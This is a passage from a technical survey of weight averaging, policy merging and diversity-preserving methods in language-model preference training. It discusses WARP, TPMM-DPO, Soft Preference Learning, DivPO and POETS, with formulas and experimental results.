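The condition is that the merged policy scores at least as well on each reward as the weighted average of the original policies' scores. Suppose each policy has a single weight θ, and the rewards are −(θ − 1)² and −(θ + 1)². The two specialist policies have θ = 1 and θ = −1, and each scores 0 on its own reward and −4 on the other. Averaging their weights gives θ = 0, which scores −1 on both rewards, above the −2 that the condition requires. Rame and colleagues prove that the condition holds approximately for quadratic rewards like these, but they justify treating rewards as quadratic only when the weights remain close.

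The usual alternative is to train a policy on a weighted sum of the rewards, which takes a new training run for every set of reward weights. Rewarded soups needs only one run per reward, and the trainer can choose the λs afterwards by testing different mixtures.

The language experiments used LLaMA-7B and reward models trained on human preferences. For summaries, one reward model measured completeness and the other factual accuracy. The merged policies covered nearly the same range of trade-offs as policies trained on weighted sums of the rewards. On a measure of distance from an ideal result, where lower is better, rewarded soups scored 0.367 on news articles and 1.176 on Reddit posts, while the policies trained on weighted sums scored 0.340 and 1.186.

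These rewards were not strongly opposed, since a summary can be both complete and accurate. In the other language tasks, all the reward models judged whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in how their developers had built them. The results are good evidence that averaging can combine compatible goals, but not that it can satisfy two groups who want opposite answers.

### WARP

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, used averaging for a different purpose, to gain more reward for a given KL divergence from the starting model. In the main experiments, all the policies have the same reward model. One iteration has three steps:

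1. Several policies start from the same weights and train separately. Each has a KL penalty towards a moving average of its own past weights.
2. The trainer merges the policies by spherical interpolation.
3. The trainer moves the merged weights part of the way back towards the start. The result is the starting point for the next iteration.

The experiments used Gemma 7B and REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm. With the original model as a fixed reference, reward stalled at about −0.62 for β = 0.1 and −0.46 for β = 0.01. With no penalty, KL divergence reached 200 in about 1,000 steps. Using the moving average as the reference matched the better of the two fixed-reference runs at low KL divergence, then reached higher rewards. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses a similar moving reference to train a Gemma 9B policy on preferences, though its penalty uses the opposite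 direction of the KL divergence.

For the second step, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes in weights that two policies have made since the start, and Ω the angle between them. With equal weights, the formula for spherical interpolation simplifies to

merged change = (δ₁ + δ₂) / (2 cos(Ω/2)).

Ramé and colleagues found that Ω, the angle between the two runs' weight changes, was close to 90°, although the runs differed only in the order of the prompts. At that angle, an ordinary average of two equally long changes is only 71% as long as either, so the merged policy ends up closer to the starting weights. Spherical interpolation multiplies this average by 1.41 to restore the length. In the experiments, it gave higher reward than ordinary averaging and a slightly higher KL divergence. The merged policy also had a higher reward than either original.

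Policies trained with identical rewards can drift apart in weight space, as the 90° angle shows, and still merge well. But spherical interpolation could be risky for policies with opposite preferences. At an angle of 170°, the two policies' weight changes nearly cancel when averaged, and the formula would enlarge the small remainder more than elevenfold, including any noise in it. Ramé and colleagues mostly merged policies trained with the same reward model, but also tried varying the reward objectives between runs.

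The third step works because KL divergence falls faster than reward as the weights move back. For a small weight change δ, Zhang and Ba give the standard approximation of the KL divergence as δᵀFδ/2, where the matrix F measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its weights. Keeping 30% of the change, as WARP does between iterations, would therefore reduce the KL divergence to 9% of its original value. If reward rose linearly with the change, the policy would keep 30% of the gain. The approximation is rough for long training runs, but the measured results had the same pattern. The interpolated policies had more reward at a given KL divergence than any stage of the original runs, and merging up to five policies improved the trade-off further.

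Ramé and colleagues ran five iterations with two policies each. Judges compared the results with those of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. A single run with a moving reference scored 0.07. WARP scored 0.13 after one iteration and 0.18 after three, then stopped improving. On GSM8K, the third iteration's model scored 66.8 and the official Gemma 7B 1.1 release scored 55.6. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they scored 57.6 and 56.4. The official model had different training, so these differences can't all be due to merging.

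Compute is another possible explanation. Three iterations took 46,000 training steps, about five times as many as a standard run of 9,000. A fairer baseline would train one policy for the same number of steps and move its weights part of the way back to their starting values every few thousand steps. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes such partial resets for a single policy. It warns that continuing from the latest policy may leave too little variety for later rounds to learn from, and may preserve flaws that those rounds can't undo.

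### Averaging or a stronger KL penalty

WARP's third step averages a policy with its starting point. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared this with other ways of reducing the "alignment tax", the loss of older skills during preference training. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B to be helpful and harmless and tested its reading comprehension, common sense and translation from French. As the reward rose, reading and translation steadily worsened, while common sense improved at first and then declined.

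In the main comparison, the model was trained on the best of 32 sampled answers to each prompt. Simple averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting than nearly all the alternatives, which included stopping early, penalising changes in weights, training only a low-rank adapter, and imitating the original model's outputs. Mixing pre-training text into the data did better than averaging on reading but worse on the other two skills, even with four times as much pre-training text as preference data.

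A separate experiment used PPO with KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The larger penalties reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging preserved more ability at the same reward. The comparison covers only three settings on one small model, and PPO was so unstable that penalties below 0.05 led to collapse before the reward peaked. Still, it agrees with WARP's finding that a strong penalty towards a fixed reference stops the reward from rising. A penalty restricts every step of training, whereas averaging is applied after the policy has learned, when one can choose how much of the change to keep.

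Lin and colleagues also divided the network into three groups of layers and gave each its own averaging ratio. On Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO, this raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 8.10% to 9.32% and the reading score from 37.47 to 38.93. They recommend an average ratio of α = 0.2. In their formula, (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ, that would keep only a fifth of the change from preference training, which seems inconsistent with their claim that alignment doesn't suffer. They may have meant 0.2 to be the original model's share.

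Their theoretical explanation is that two models can rely on different features of the text, and an average that draws on both is less likely to fail. In their simplified model, averaging helps most when the tasks are similar and the features are different. If this is right, policies that are too similar gain little from merging. The ideal policies would have learned different things without moving so far apart that their average performs poorly.

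### Recovering varied answers

Averaging can also restore diversity within a single policy. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on worked mathematics solutions. With longer training, the chance that a single answer was correct (Pass@1) kept rising, but the chance that at least one of several answers was correct (Pass@k) soon began to fall. The models had started to repeat one line of reasoning for each question.

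If a model answers a question correctly with probability ρ, Pass@k for that question is 1 − (1 − ρ)^k. A model with ρ = 50% on each of two questions has a Pass@1 of 50% and a Pass@4 of 94%. A model that always solves the first question and never the second has the same Pass@1, but its Pass@4 is 50%, because further attempts don't help.

Dang and colleagues averaged the latest checkpoint with an early one, with equal weight. For Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, the merged model had a better Pass@1 than the latest checkpoint and a better Pass@k than the early one. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the merged Gemma model did 5–7% better than the latest checkpoint when a majority vote or a reward model chose among several answers. It was also a better starting point for GRPO, reaching a higher Pass@1 with less data.

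Dang and colleagues prove, for a simplified problem with several equally good answers, that training without a KL penalty eventually settles on one of them. With a penalty, the good answers keep their original proportions. A KL penalty at the GRPO stage can therefore preserve variety, but it can't restore what the policy had already lost. An early checkpoint still has that variety, and averaging recovers some of it.

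These experiments merged checkpoints from one training run and used problems with known solutions. Results may differ with human preferences, because people may dislike many of the extra answers the early checkpoint produces.

### TPMM-DPO: merging stages into a reference

*TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) applies averaging to multi-round preference training. In ordinary iterative DPO, the policy from one round becomes the reference for the next, so any errors it has learned carry over. TPMM-DPO instead builds the next reference by merging the starting model with all the policies so far, which are successive stages of one run rather than separate policies trained in parallel. The merged model serves only as a reference, and the final product is the unmerged policy from the last round.

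Preference pairs determine how much each stage contributes. The stages' own weights stay frozen, and the algorithm learns only their shares α₀, α₁, …, which are positive and add up to one. For a merged model π*, it minimises

average of −log σ(β[log π*(y_w|x) − log π*(y_l|x)]) − λH(α).

The first term favours mixtures that give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. H(α) is the entropy of the shares, and it keeps one stage from dominating the mixture. Without it (λ = 0), nearly all the weight went to a single checkpoint and the final win rate was 63.0%, compared with 68.4% at λ = 0.1.

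Fu and Xue trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds. The first round used human preference pairs about helpfulness. In later rounds, the policy generated new answers and a reward model labelled them. In the main experiment, Fu and Xue deliberately swapped 10% of the labels. The table shows the percentage of the time GPT-4.1-nano preferred each policy's answers to the starting model's.

| Reference after the first round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
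|---|---|---|---|
| Previous policy (iterative DPO) | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| Equal average of all stages | 56.8 | 62.4 | 63.7 |
| Learned average (TPMM-DPO) | 56.8 | 62.9 | 68.4 |

On prompts from a different dataset, the third-round scores were 51.1, 57.2 and 58.7, so most of the benefit there came from averaging itself and little from learning the shares. The strongest competing method, rDPO, which corrects the loss for wrong labels, reached 65.9 on the main test. Fu and Xue also report higher scores from a "gold" reward model, but the same model had labelled the training pairs, so those scores are not independent evidence.

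TPMM-DPO is presented as protection against noisy labels. In the third round, it led iterative DPO by 5.7 points with 30% of labels swapped but by 6.9 points with none swapped, so resistance to noise can't be the whole explanation for its lead. With 50% or 70% swapped, TPMM-DPO also got worse between the first and third rounds. No method could be expected to learn the right preferences from such labels alone, since at 50% they are random and at 70% most are wrong.

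A simpler explanation is that the merged reference stays closer to the start. Suppose each round reaches the exact solution, all stages have equal shares, and averaging weights acts like averaging log-odds. From a 50/50 start, a policy's log-odds after n rounds are then

(reward gap / β) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

After ten rounds the sum is 2.93, whereas iterative DPO would have moved ten full steps. A useful control would therefore keep the starting model as the reference in all three rounds, but Fu and Xue don't report one.

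The formula also suggests that policies using the method separately would drift apart much more slowly than under iterative DPO, but would never quite stop. For the groups that prefer answer A 60% and 40% of the time, ten rounds at β = 1 would leave the policies choosing A 76.6% and 23.4% of the time, compared with 98.3% and 1.7% under iterative DPO. Merging the stages of both policies into one common reference would stop the drift, for the same reason that Distral's central policy does.

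### Averaged weights compared with an output ensemble

A trainer with several finished policies can also keep them all and combine their answers, but an output ensemble of three policies takes about three times as much computation per prompt as one policy. An averaged model takes the same amount of computation as one policy, however many policies were averaged.

Rame and colleagues show that averaging the weights of policies that are close together approximates an ensemble of their predictions, so averaging loses little accuracy while using less compute. Both methods tend to suppress a mistake that only one policy makes, but neither helps with a mistake that all the policies share. An ensemble is more robust when the policies are far apart, and it can combine models with different architectures, whose weights can't be averaged directly.

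One can also average the models' logits while they run. *LAPO* (2026) does this with a frozen reference and a policy in training, in place of the KL penalty. It samples rollouts from the mixture, so the reference influences every token. This gives the exact geometric mean of the two models' distributions at each token, but requires running both models.

Averaging two policies' weights or logits can hide a disagreement between them. Suppose users ask whether a ten-year-old should have a phone. One policy answers "yes" 90% of the time, "it depends" 9.9% and "no" 0.1%. The other swaps the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If the merged model takes the geometric mean of the two policies' probabilities, "yes", "it depends" and "no" get values of 0.03, 0.099 and 0.03 before rescaling. The merged model then answers "it depends" 62% of the time, and "yes" and "no" 19% each.

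The merged policy's most common answer is one that both originals seldom gave. Its answers look cautious and don't show that it came from two policies that strongly disagreed. Two policies that each answered "it depends" 62% of the time could produce exactly the same average. An output ensemble would show the disagreement if it kept the answers separate, because one policy would nearly always answer "yes" and the other "no". Averaging their probabilities would give 45% "yes", 45% "no" and 10% "it depends", which could also come from two undecided policies.

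Averaging reward models causes the same loss. *WARM* (Rame, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of several reward models to cope with inconsistent human preferences and with answers unlike those in the training data. The averaged model may well score answers better than any of the originals, but it gives only one score. The separate models might have given very different scores, and a wide spread would have been a reason not to trust the result.

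Merging leaves the original policies intact, so a trainer can use the average for everyday requests and still run the originals on a small sample of prompts. Only the sample then requires the compute of the full ensemble. The merged policy's answer most needs checking on prompts where the originals give opposite answers.

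## Keeping policies different on purpose

A trainer may want to keep policies different because searching for varied solutions and gauging uncertainty both depend on those differences. Checking a merged policy against its originals also only helps if the originals still disagree.

Making a policy's answers more varied usually lowers its average reward. When there are two answers, a policy earns the highest average reward by always giving the better one. Moving probability to the other answer lowers the average by the probability moved times the gap between the two rewards. In the 60/40 example, where the gap is 0.405, reducing A's probability from 98.3% to 60% lowers the average reward by 0.155. If B were wrong and the gap were 5, the same change would lower it by 1.9. Variety therefore reduces reward much less when people like the answers about equally than when only one answer is right.

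Keeping policies different involves a trade-off between diversity and alignment if alignment means earning as much reward as possible. But if it means representing everyone whose preferences were used in training, a policy that almost always favours the responses most people prefer is not well aligned either.

### Diversity within and between policies

A single policy can give varied answers (within-policy diversity), or several policies can each stick to a different answer (between-policy diversity). Entropy measures the variety within a policy. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of the policies from their arithmetic mean, measures the variety between them. The two are related by

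entropy of the mean = average entropy of the policies + Jensen-Shannon divergence.

The table shows this for two policies that choose between answers A and B.

| Probability of A under the two policies | Average entropy within policies | Divergence between policies | Entropy of the pooled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.693 |
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

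If training moves the policies down the table, each becomes more repetitive while the differences between them grow, and moving them up does the opposite. The pooled answers are half A and half B in every row, so they can't show which kind of diversity the set has. Both kinds disappear if every policy ends up answering only A.

### Where post-training loses diversity

Preference training often starts from a model whose outputs have already lost much of their variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced this loss in the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers published a checkpoint from every stage of training after the base model. The study covered three training routes. The Think models learned to reason at length before answering, and the Instruct models learned to answer directly.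 Both went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
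|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | | | −7 | 93 |

The fine-tuning figure for Instruct is misleading on its own because that stage started from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint, not the base model, and raised diversity from 38% of the original level to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. The 2.3 million Think examples came from only two teacher models, while the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources. Making the Think models answer without reasoning reduced their accuracy on hard tasks but hardly changed the diversity of their answers, so the reasoning format was not the cause.

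Some of the lost variety was incorrect answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on short programming problems and 83% on instructions with checkable constraints. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety, but its versions solved only 49–61% of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

The DPO stages used preference pairs, some judged by a GPT model. DPO removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think, probably because Think had little left. The starting model may therefore matter as much as the coupling between policies. A KL penalty towards a narrow model keeps a policy narrow, and peers that start as copies of that model have few different answers to share. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity within each model, so we can only infer how much narrow data also makes separate policies alike.

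### A separate reward for variety

Preference training can narrow a policy even if the starting model is varied. Slocum and colleagues prove that this training exaggerates majorities. With ample data, the Bradley-Terry model makes exp(r) for each answer proportional to p, the share of people who prefer it. Substituting this into the exact solution gives their formula, π_ref · p^(1/β).

The result also holds for more than two answers, provided a single set of rewards can describe the preferences. In one of the paper's examples, 55% of people think a higher minimum wage is the best way to reduce income inequality, and the rest split 20%, 15% and 10% among three other measures. With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the best policy would recommend a higher minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time.

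Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), splits the KL penalty into its two parts and gives each its own weight. The trainer maximises

average reward + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref).

H(π) is the policy's entropy. The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is high when the policy writes text that the reference considers improbable. The solution is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α).

Setting α = β gives ordinary preference training. With α = 1 and a uniform reference, the policy gives each answer as often as people prefer it. But a large α also weakens the reference's influence. Suppose two responses earn the same reward, but one is a million times less probable than the other under the reference. At β = 0.1 and α = 1, it is only four times less probable under the trained policy. Matching the data exactly would also reproduce its errors. Raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, one of the datasets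 Slocum and colleagues used, and much of this disagreement is thought to be noise.

They got the best results with α only moderately above β. For a test on mathematics, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on GPT-4's preferences from UltraFeedback. The table shows how often at least one attempt at a GSM8K problem was correct. It includes the usual alternative of training with DPO and raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random.

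| Problems | Attempts | DPO (%) | DPO, sampling temperature 1.1 (%) | SPL, α/β = 1.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 34.2 | 26.4 | 24.3 |
| Easy | 128 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| Medium | 1 | 9.0 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Medium | 128 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 |
| Hard | 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Hard | 128 | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 |

SPL helped only when the problems were hard and the model had many attempts. On easy problems, it reduced first-attempt accuracy by almost ten points. Its advantage on hard problems also depended on the sampling method. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p sampling, which excludes tokens much less probable than the most likely one, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on harder competition problems.

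Models trained with SPL on human preferences from HH-RLHF generally gave more varied chat responses than models trained with DPO, at the same quality. Their text also stayed readable at settings where a higher sampling temperature produced nonsense, although a large enough α still reduced quality.

When a trainer uses SPL on several policies, the gap between two policies' log-odds becomes the difference in their rewards divided by α instead of β. In the 60/40 example with β = 0.1, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 would change the two policies' probabilities of A from 98% and 2% to 88% and 12%. Each policy would become more varied, but the two would also move closer together.

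### Preferring rare answers

In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) keep the ordinary DPO loss but change how they choose preference pairs. Their method, DivPO, samples many responses to each prompt and scores them with a rule or a reward model. A threshold ρ defines a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. If scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, the high group contains responses scoring at least 7 and the low group those scoring at most 3. DivPO uses the rarest response in the high group as the preferred one and the most common response in the low group as the rejected one. Lanchantin and colleagues measured rarity using the policy's own probabilities, word counts or another language model.

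Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation. The original model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. The reward checked only the format, so every valid answer received the same reward. For each of the three attributes, the researchers divided the number of distinct values by the number of valid answers. The average across attributes was 24.1% for the original model, 8.5% after DPO on freshly sampled answers, and 54.1% after DivPO based on word counts. With DivPO, 99.8% of the answers still had the right format.

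When answers varied in quality, increasing diversity lowered quality somewhat. One task asked for five words to use in a story with a given title, and ArmoRM scored the lists. At ρ = 30%, DivPO's lists had 74.6% more distinct words than DPO's, but their quality score was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", sixteen DPO lists contained 31 distinct words and used "witness" eleven times, while sixteen DivPO lists contained 58 distinct words.

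Lanchantin and colleagues then had the original model write a paragraph from each list. The trade-off became clearer as they raised ρ:

| Source of the word lists | Distinct words in the stories | ArmoRM score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 765.6 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708.1 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 736.7 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814.4 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921.1 | 0.1528 |

Distinct words are an imperfect measure of variety. In the Olmo study, Karouzos and colleagues found that Think's stories used far more varied wording than the base model's (0.80 compared with 0.23), but the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. DivPO's stories could also differ more in vocabulary than in plot. The DivPO experiments used no human preference labels, and the quality scores in the story tasks came from the same reward model that had selected the training pairs.

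DivPO compares each answer with others from the same policy, so it mainly increases diversity within that policy. A trainer with several policies could instead favour good answers that the other policies rarely give. This would push the policies apart, and the quality threshold would limit the resulting loss of reward.

### Generators and critics with separate training data

Another way to keep policies different is to give each one its own training data and role. Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, made six copies of one model and trained three as generators, which give first answers, and three as critics, which revise them. Each iteration of training has five steps:

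1. Each generator answers every question.
2. Each critic reads a summary of the other agents' answers and writes a new answer.
3. A majority vote among the critics' answers decides which answer to treat as correct.
4. Each generator trains on those of its own first answers that agree with the vote.
5. Each critic trains on exchanges that end in agreement with the vote. Some begin with a wrong answer, to teach correction, and others are right throughout.

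The copies are coupled because they take one another's answers as input and the vote selects all their training data. But each generator is trained only on its own output, so the generators' methods can drift apart, as under XGRPO.

The training used neither human preferences nor a verifier, and the vote was often wrong for the weaker models. Before training, debate among copies of Mistral 7B gave the right answer on only 18.2% of MATH problems. Most of the answers counted as correct in the first iteration were therefore probably wrong, but accuracy still improved.

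The table shows accuracy on the easier levels of MATH after one iteration, with 500 questions for training and another 500 for testing. Most standard errors are about two points.

| Method | GPT-3.5 (%) | Phi-3 (%) | Mistral (%) | LLaMA-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 46.8 | 45.6 | 16.6 | 46.8 |
| Debate without training | 55.7 | 53.4 | 18.2 | 51.6 |
| One trained model, debating with its copies | 56.8 | 56.8 | 19.2 | 52.4 |
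| Separately trained generators, no trained critics | 50.8 | 56.6 | 19.0 | 50.5 |
| Separately trained generators and critics | 60.6 | 58.8 | 22.5 | 57.4 |

The complete method did best, but separate generators on their own did no better than one trained model used several times. The gain after one iteration therefore seems to depend on the critics. None of the comparisons included a single generator and a single critic trained on all the models' answers, which would show whether each role needs several different models.

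Separate training may matter more in later iterations. Over five iterations, the full method's accuracy rose from 58.8% to 66.0% for Phi-3 and from 22.5% to 28.2% for Mistral. A single model trained on the debate's answers stopped improving after the first iteration and then got worse.

Subramaniam and colleagues measured diversity in four ways:

- how improbable one critic found the other critics' answers;
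- how far apart the answers were in meaning;
- what share of the agents disagreed with the majority;
- the KL divergence between answers, estimated with the probabilities that a separate model, Gemma-2, gave to their text.

By these measures, the diversity of the separate agents' answers stayed about the same or increased over the iterations, while that of the single model's answers fell. But as in Sparta, the comparison mixes the two kinds of diversity, because the separate agents' answers reflected both random sampling and differences between policies, while the single model's copies could differ only through sampling. The Gemma-2 estimate also uses an outside model to compare the texts, so it isn't the KL divergence between the agents' own distributions.

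Subramaniam and colleagues use a simple model with three topics to explain how identical copies can specialise. At each iteration, a copy's skill in a topic, s, becomes s(1 + s), and its three skills are then rescaled to add up to one. A copy that happens to start at 36%, 32% and 32% reaches about 42% in its best topic after five iterations, and would eventually know only that topic. If three copies each specialised completely in a different topic, two of the three would be wrong on every question, and a majority vote would fail. The copies therefore need to solve problems differently but share enough skills to recognise a good answer.

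Subramaniam and colleagues needed 120–240 GB of graphics memory and 12–24 hours to run their six trained models. To reduce these requirements, they also tried using a single model for LLaMA-3, giving it a different identity and role in each prompt. This scored 50.8%, slightly below untrained debate.

### An ensemble that represents uncertainty

An ensemble needs far fewer computing resources if its members share nearly all their weights. *POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) uses such an ensemble to improve exploration in reinforcement learning. Its policies differ where the data leave the reward uncertain, and the algorithm uses these differences to select what to try next.

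As in DPO, a policy's probabilities imply a reward for every answer, up to a constant, so two members that give an answer different probabilities estimate its reward differently. For each group of answers, the algorithm subtracts the group's average from both the observed and the implied rewards, which removes the constant. It then trains each member to reduce the squared difference between the two. Menet and colleagues prove that, apart from scaling, the resulting update matches GRPO's, so GRPO is the case with a single member.

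The ensemble stays diverse because each member gives each answer its own random weight. The weights follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so a member ignores about 37% of the answers, counts another 37% once, and counts the rest two or more times. If two answers are equally good, one member may learn mostly from the first and another mostly from the second. A randomly chosen member answers each prompt, which approximates Thompson sampling. The ensemble tries an untested answer if some member rates it highly, and the actual reward then corrects the members that were wrong.

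The members share a trunk containing almost all the model's weights, and each has its own small low-rank adapter on the final layer. The trunk also learns, but the adapters learn 10 to 100 times faster so that the members separate. With an 8-billion-parameter model, training 16 members took 127.1 seconds per round, 7.7% longer than the 118.0 seconds for a single policy. Memory use rose by 16.8%, from 116.0 to 135.5 GB, whereas 16 full copies would need about 16 times the memory.

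Menet and colleagues tested POETS with 25 random seeds on several design problems, including proteins, drug-like molecules and quantum circuits, using task-specific scores as rewards. Overall, POETS found good solutions in fewer trials than GRPO and the other methods tested. Its advantage over GRPO grew when the algorithms trained again on old answers, as POETS improved further while GRPO converged too early on mediocre solutions. In the protein task, the divergence between members rose quickly from zero, then fell once they had found the best solution.

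On competition mathematics questions with a verifier, GRPO again overfitted when it trained repeatedly on the same questions or answers, and POETS overfitted less. In a programming experiment, each problem had on average 2.65 public tests for training and 37.35 hidden tests for evaluation. GRPO learned to pass the public tests without a matching improvement on the hidden ones, while POETS improved on both. But Menet and colleagues had given GRPO the same kind of fast-learning adapter as POETS, which contributed to its overfitting. This isolates the effect of having several members, but the comparison is weaker evidence about GRPO as people normally use it. The theoretical guarantee for POETS covers exact Thompson sampling, not the approximation that POETS makes with shared weights.

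None of these experiments used preference pairs, but the idea can be applied to DPO by weighting every pair randomly and separately for each member. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B. With 24 comparisons, the standard error of the observed share is ten percentage points, so the weighted share preferring A will be about 50% for some members and 70% for others. At β = 0.1, with a reference policy that chooses A and B equally often, these members would learn to choose A 50% and 99.98% of the time, respectively. With 2,400 comparisons, the shares would be about 59% and 61%, and the policies would choose A 97.4% and 98.9% of the time.

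Disagreement in such an ensemble therefore shrinks as data accumulate, even if people remain divided. It shows where more comparisons would help, but it can't replace separate policies for groups with different tastes. POETS shows that policies can differ usefully while sharing a reference, answers and most of their weights, as long as the trainer leaves part of each policy free to differ and varies what the members learn from the shared answers.

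### Groups of models trained on their own output

Differences between models may also slow the damage from training on generated text. When a model trains repeatedly on its own output, its mistakes build up and rare information disappears, a process called model collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) tests whether a group of models resists this better than a single model.

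Hodel and West used groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small language models, all copies of either OPT-125M or GPT-2. In the first iteration, they divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text equally among the models in a group. Each model trained on its share and generated new text, which they pooled, shuffled and divided equally for the next iteration. They did this ten times and measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. The models learned only to imitate the text they received, without any preference data.

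A single model trained on all the data had the lowest average perplexity if the experiment ran for fewer than four iterations with OPT-125M or fewer than three with GPT-2. In longer runs, larger groups did better, and over all ten iterations the best group size was four for both kinds of model. The group of sixteen started badly, because each model had only a sixteenth of the text, but improved over time. When Hodel and West extended the OPT-125M experiment to twenty iterations, the best group size rose above four.

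Larger models and more data made the collapse worse in the smallest groups, and so increased the benefit of having more models. Adding 10% real text in each iration, or generating text with more randomness, reduced the collapse, but neither change mattered as much as the number of models.

It is less certain that diversity caused the improvement. Hodel and West measure diversity by the number of equally weighted models, so two nearly identical models count as two. After the first iteration, every model in a group trained on a random sample of the same pooled text, which may have left the models quite similar. Each model in a larger group also trained on less text per iteration and so made fewer updates, which alone might have slowed its collapse. Training a single model on a quarter of the text per iteration would help separate this effect from the benefit of having four models.

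The experiment suggests that sharing output does not by itself prevent coupled policies from collapsing, and that the best number of policies depends on how long they train. Many experiments with repeated preference training run for only about three rounds, which is roughly when several models began to outperform one in this experiment. Preference training could delay collapse by filtering out some bad answers, but it could also speed it up by favouring the majority's answers in every round.
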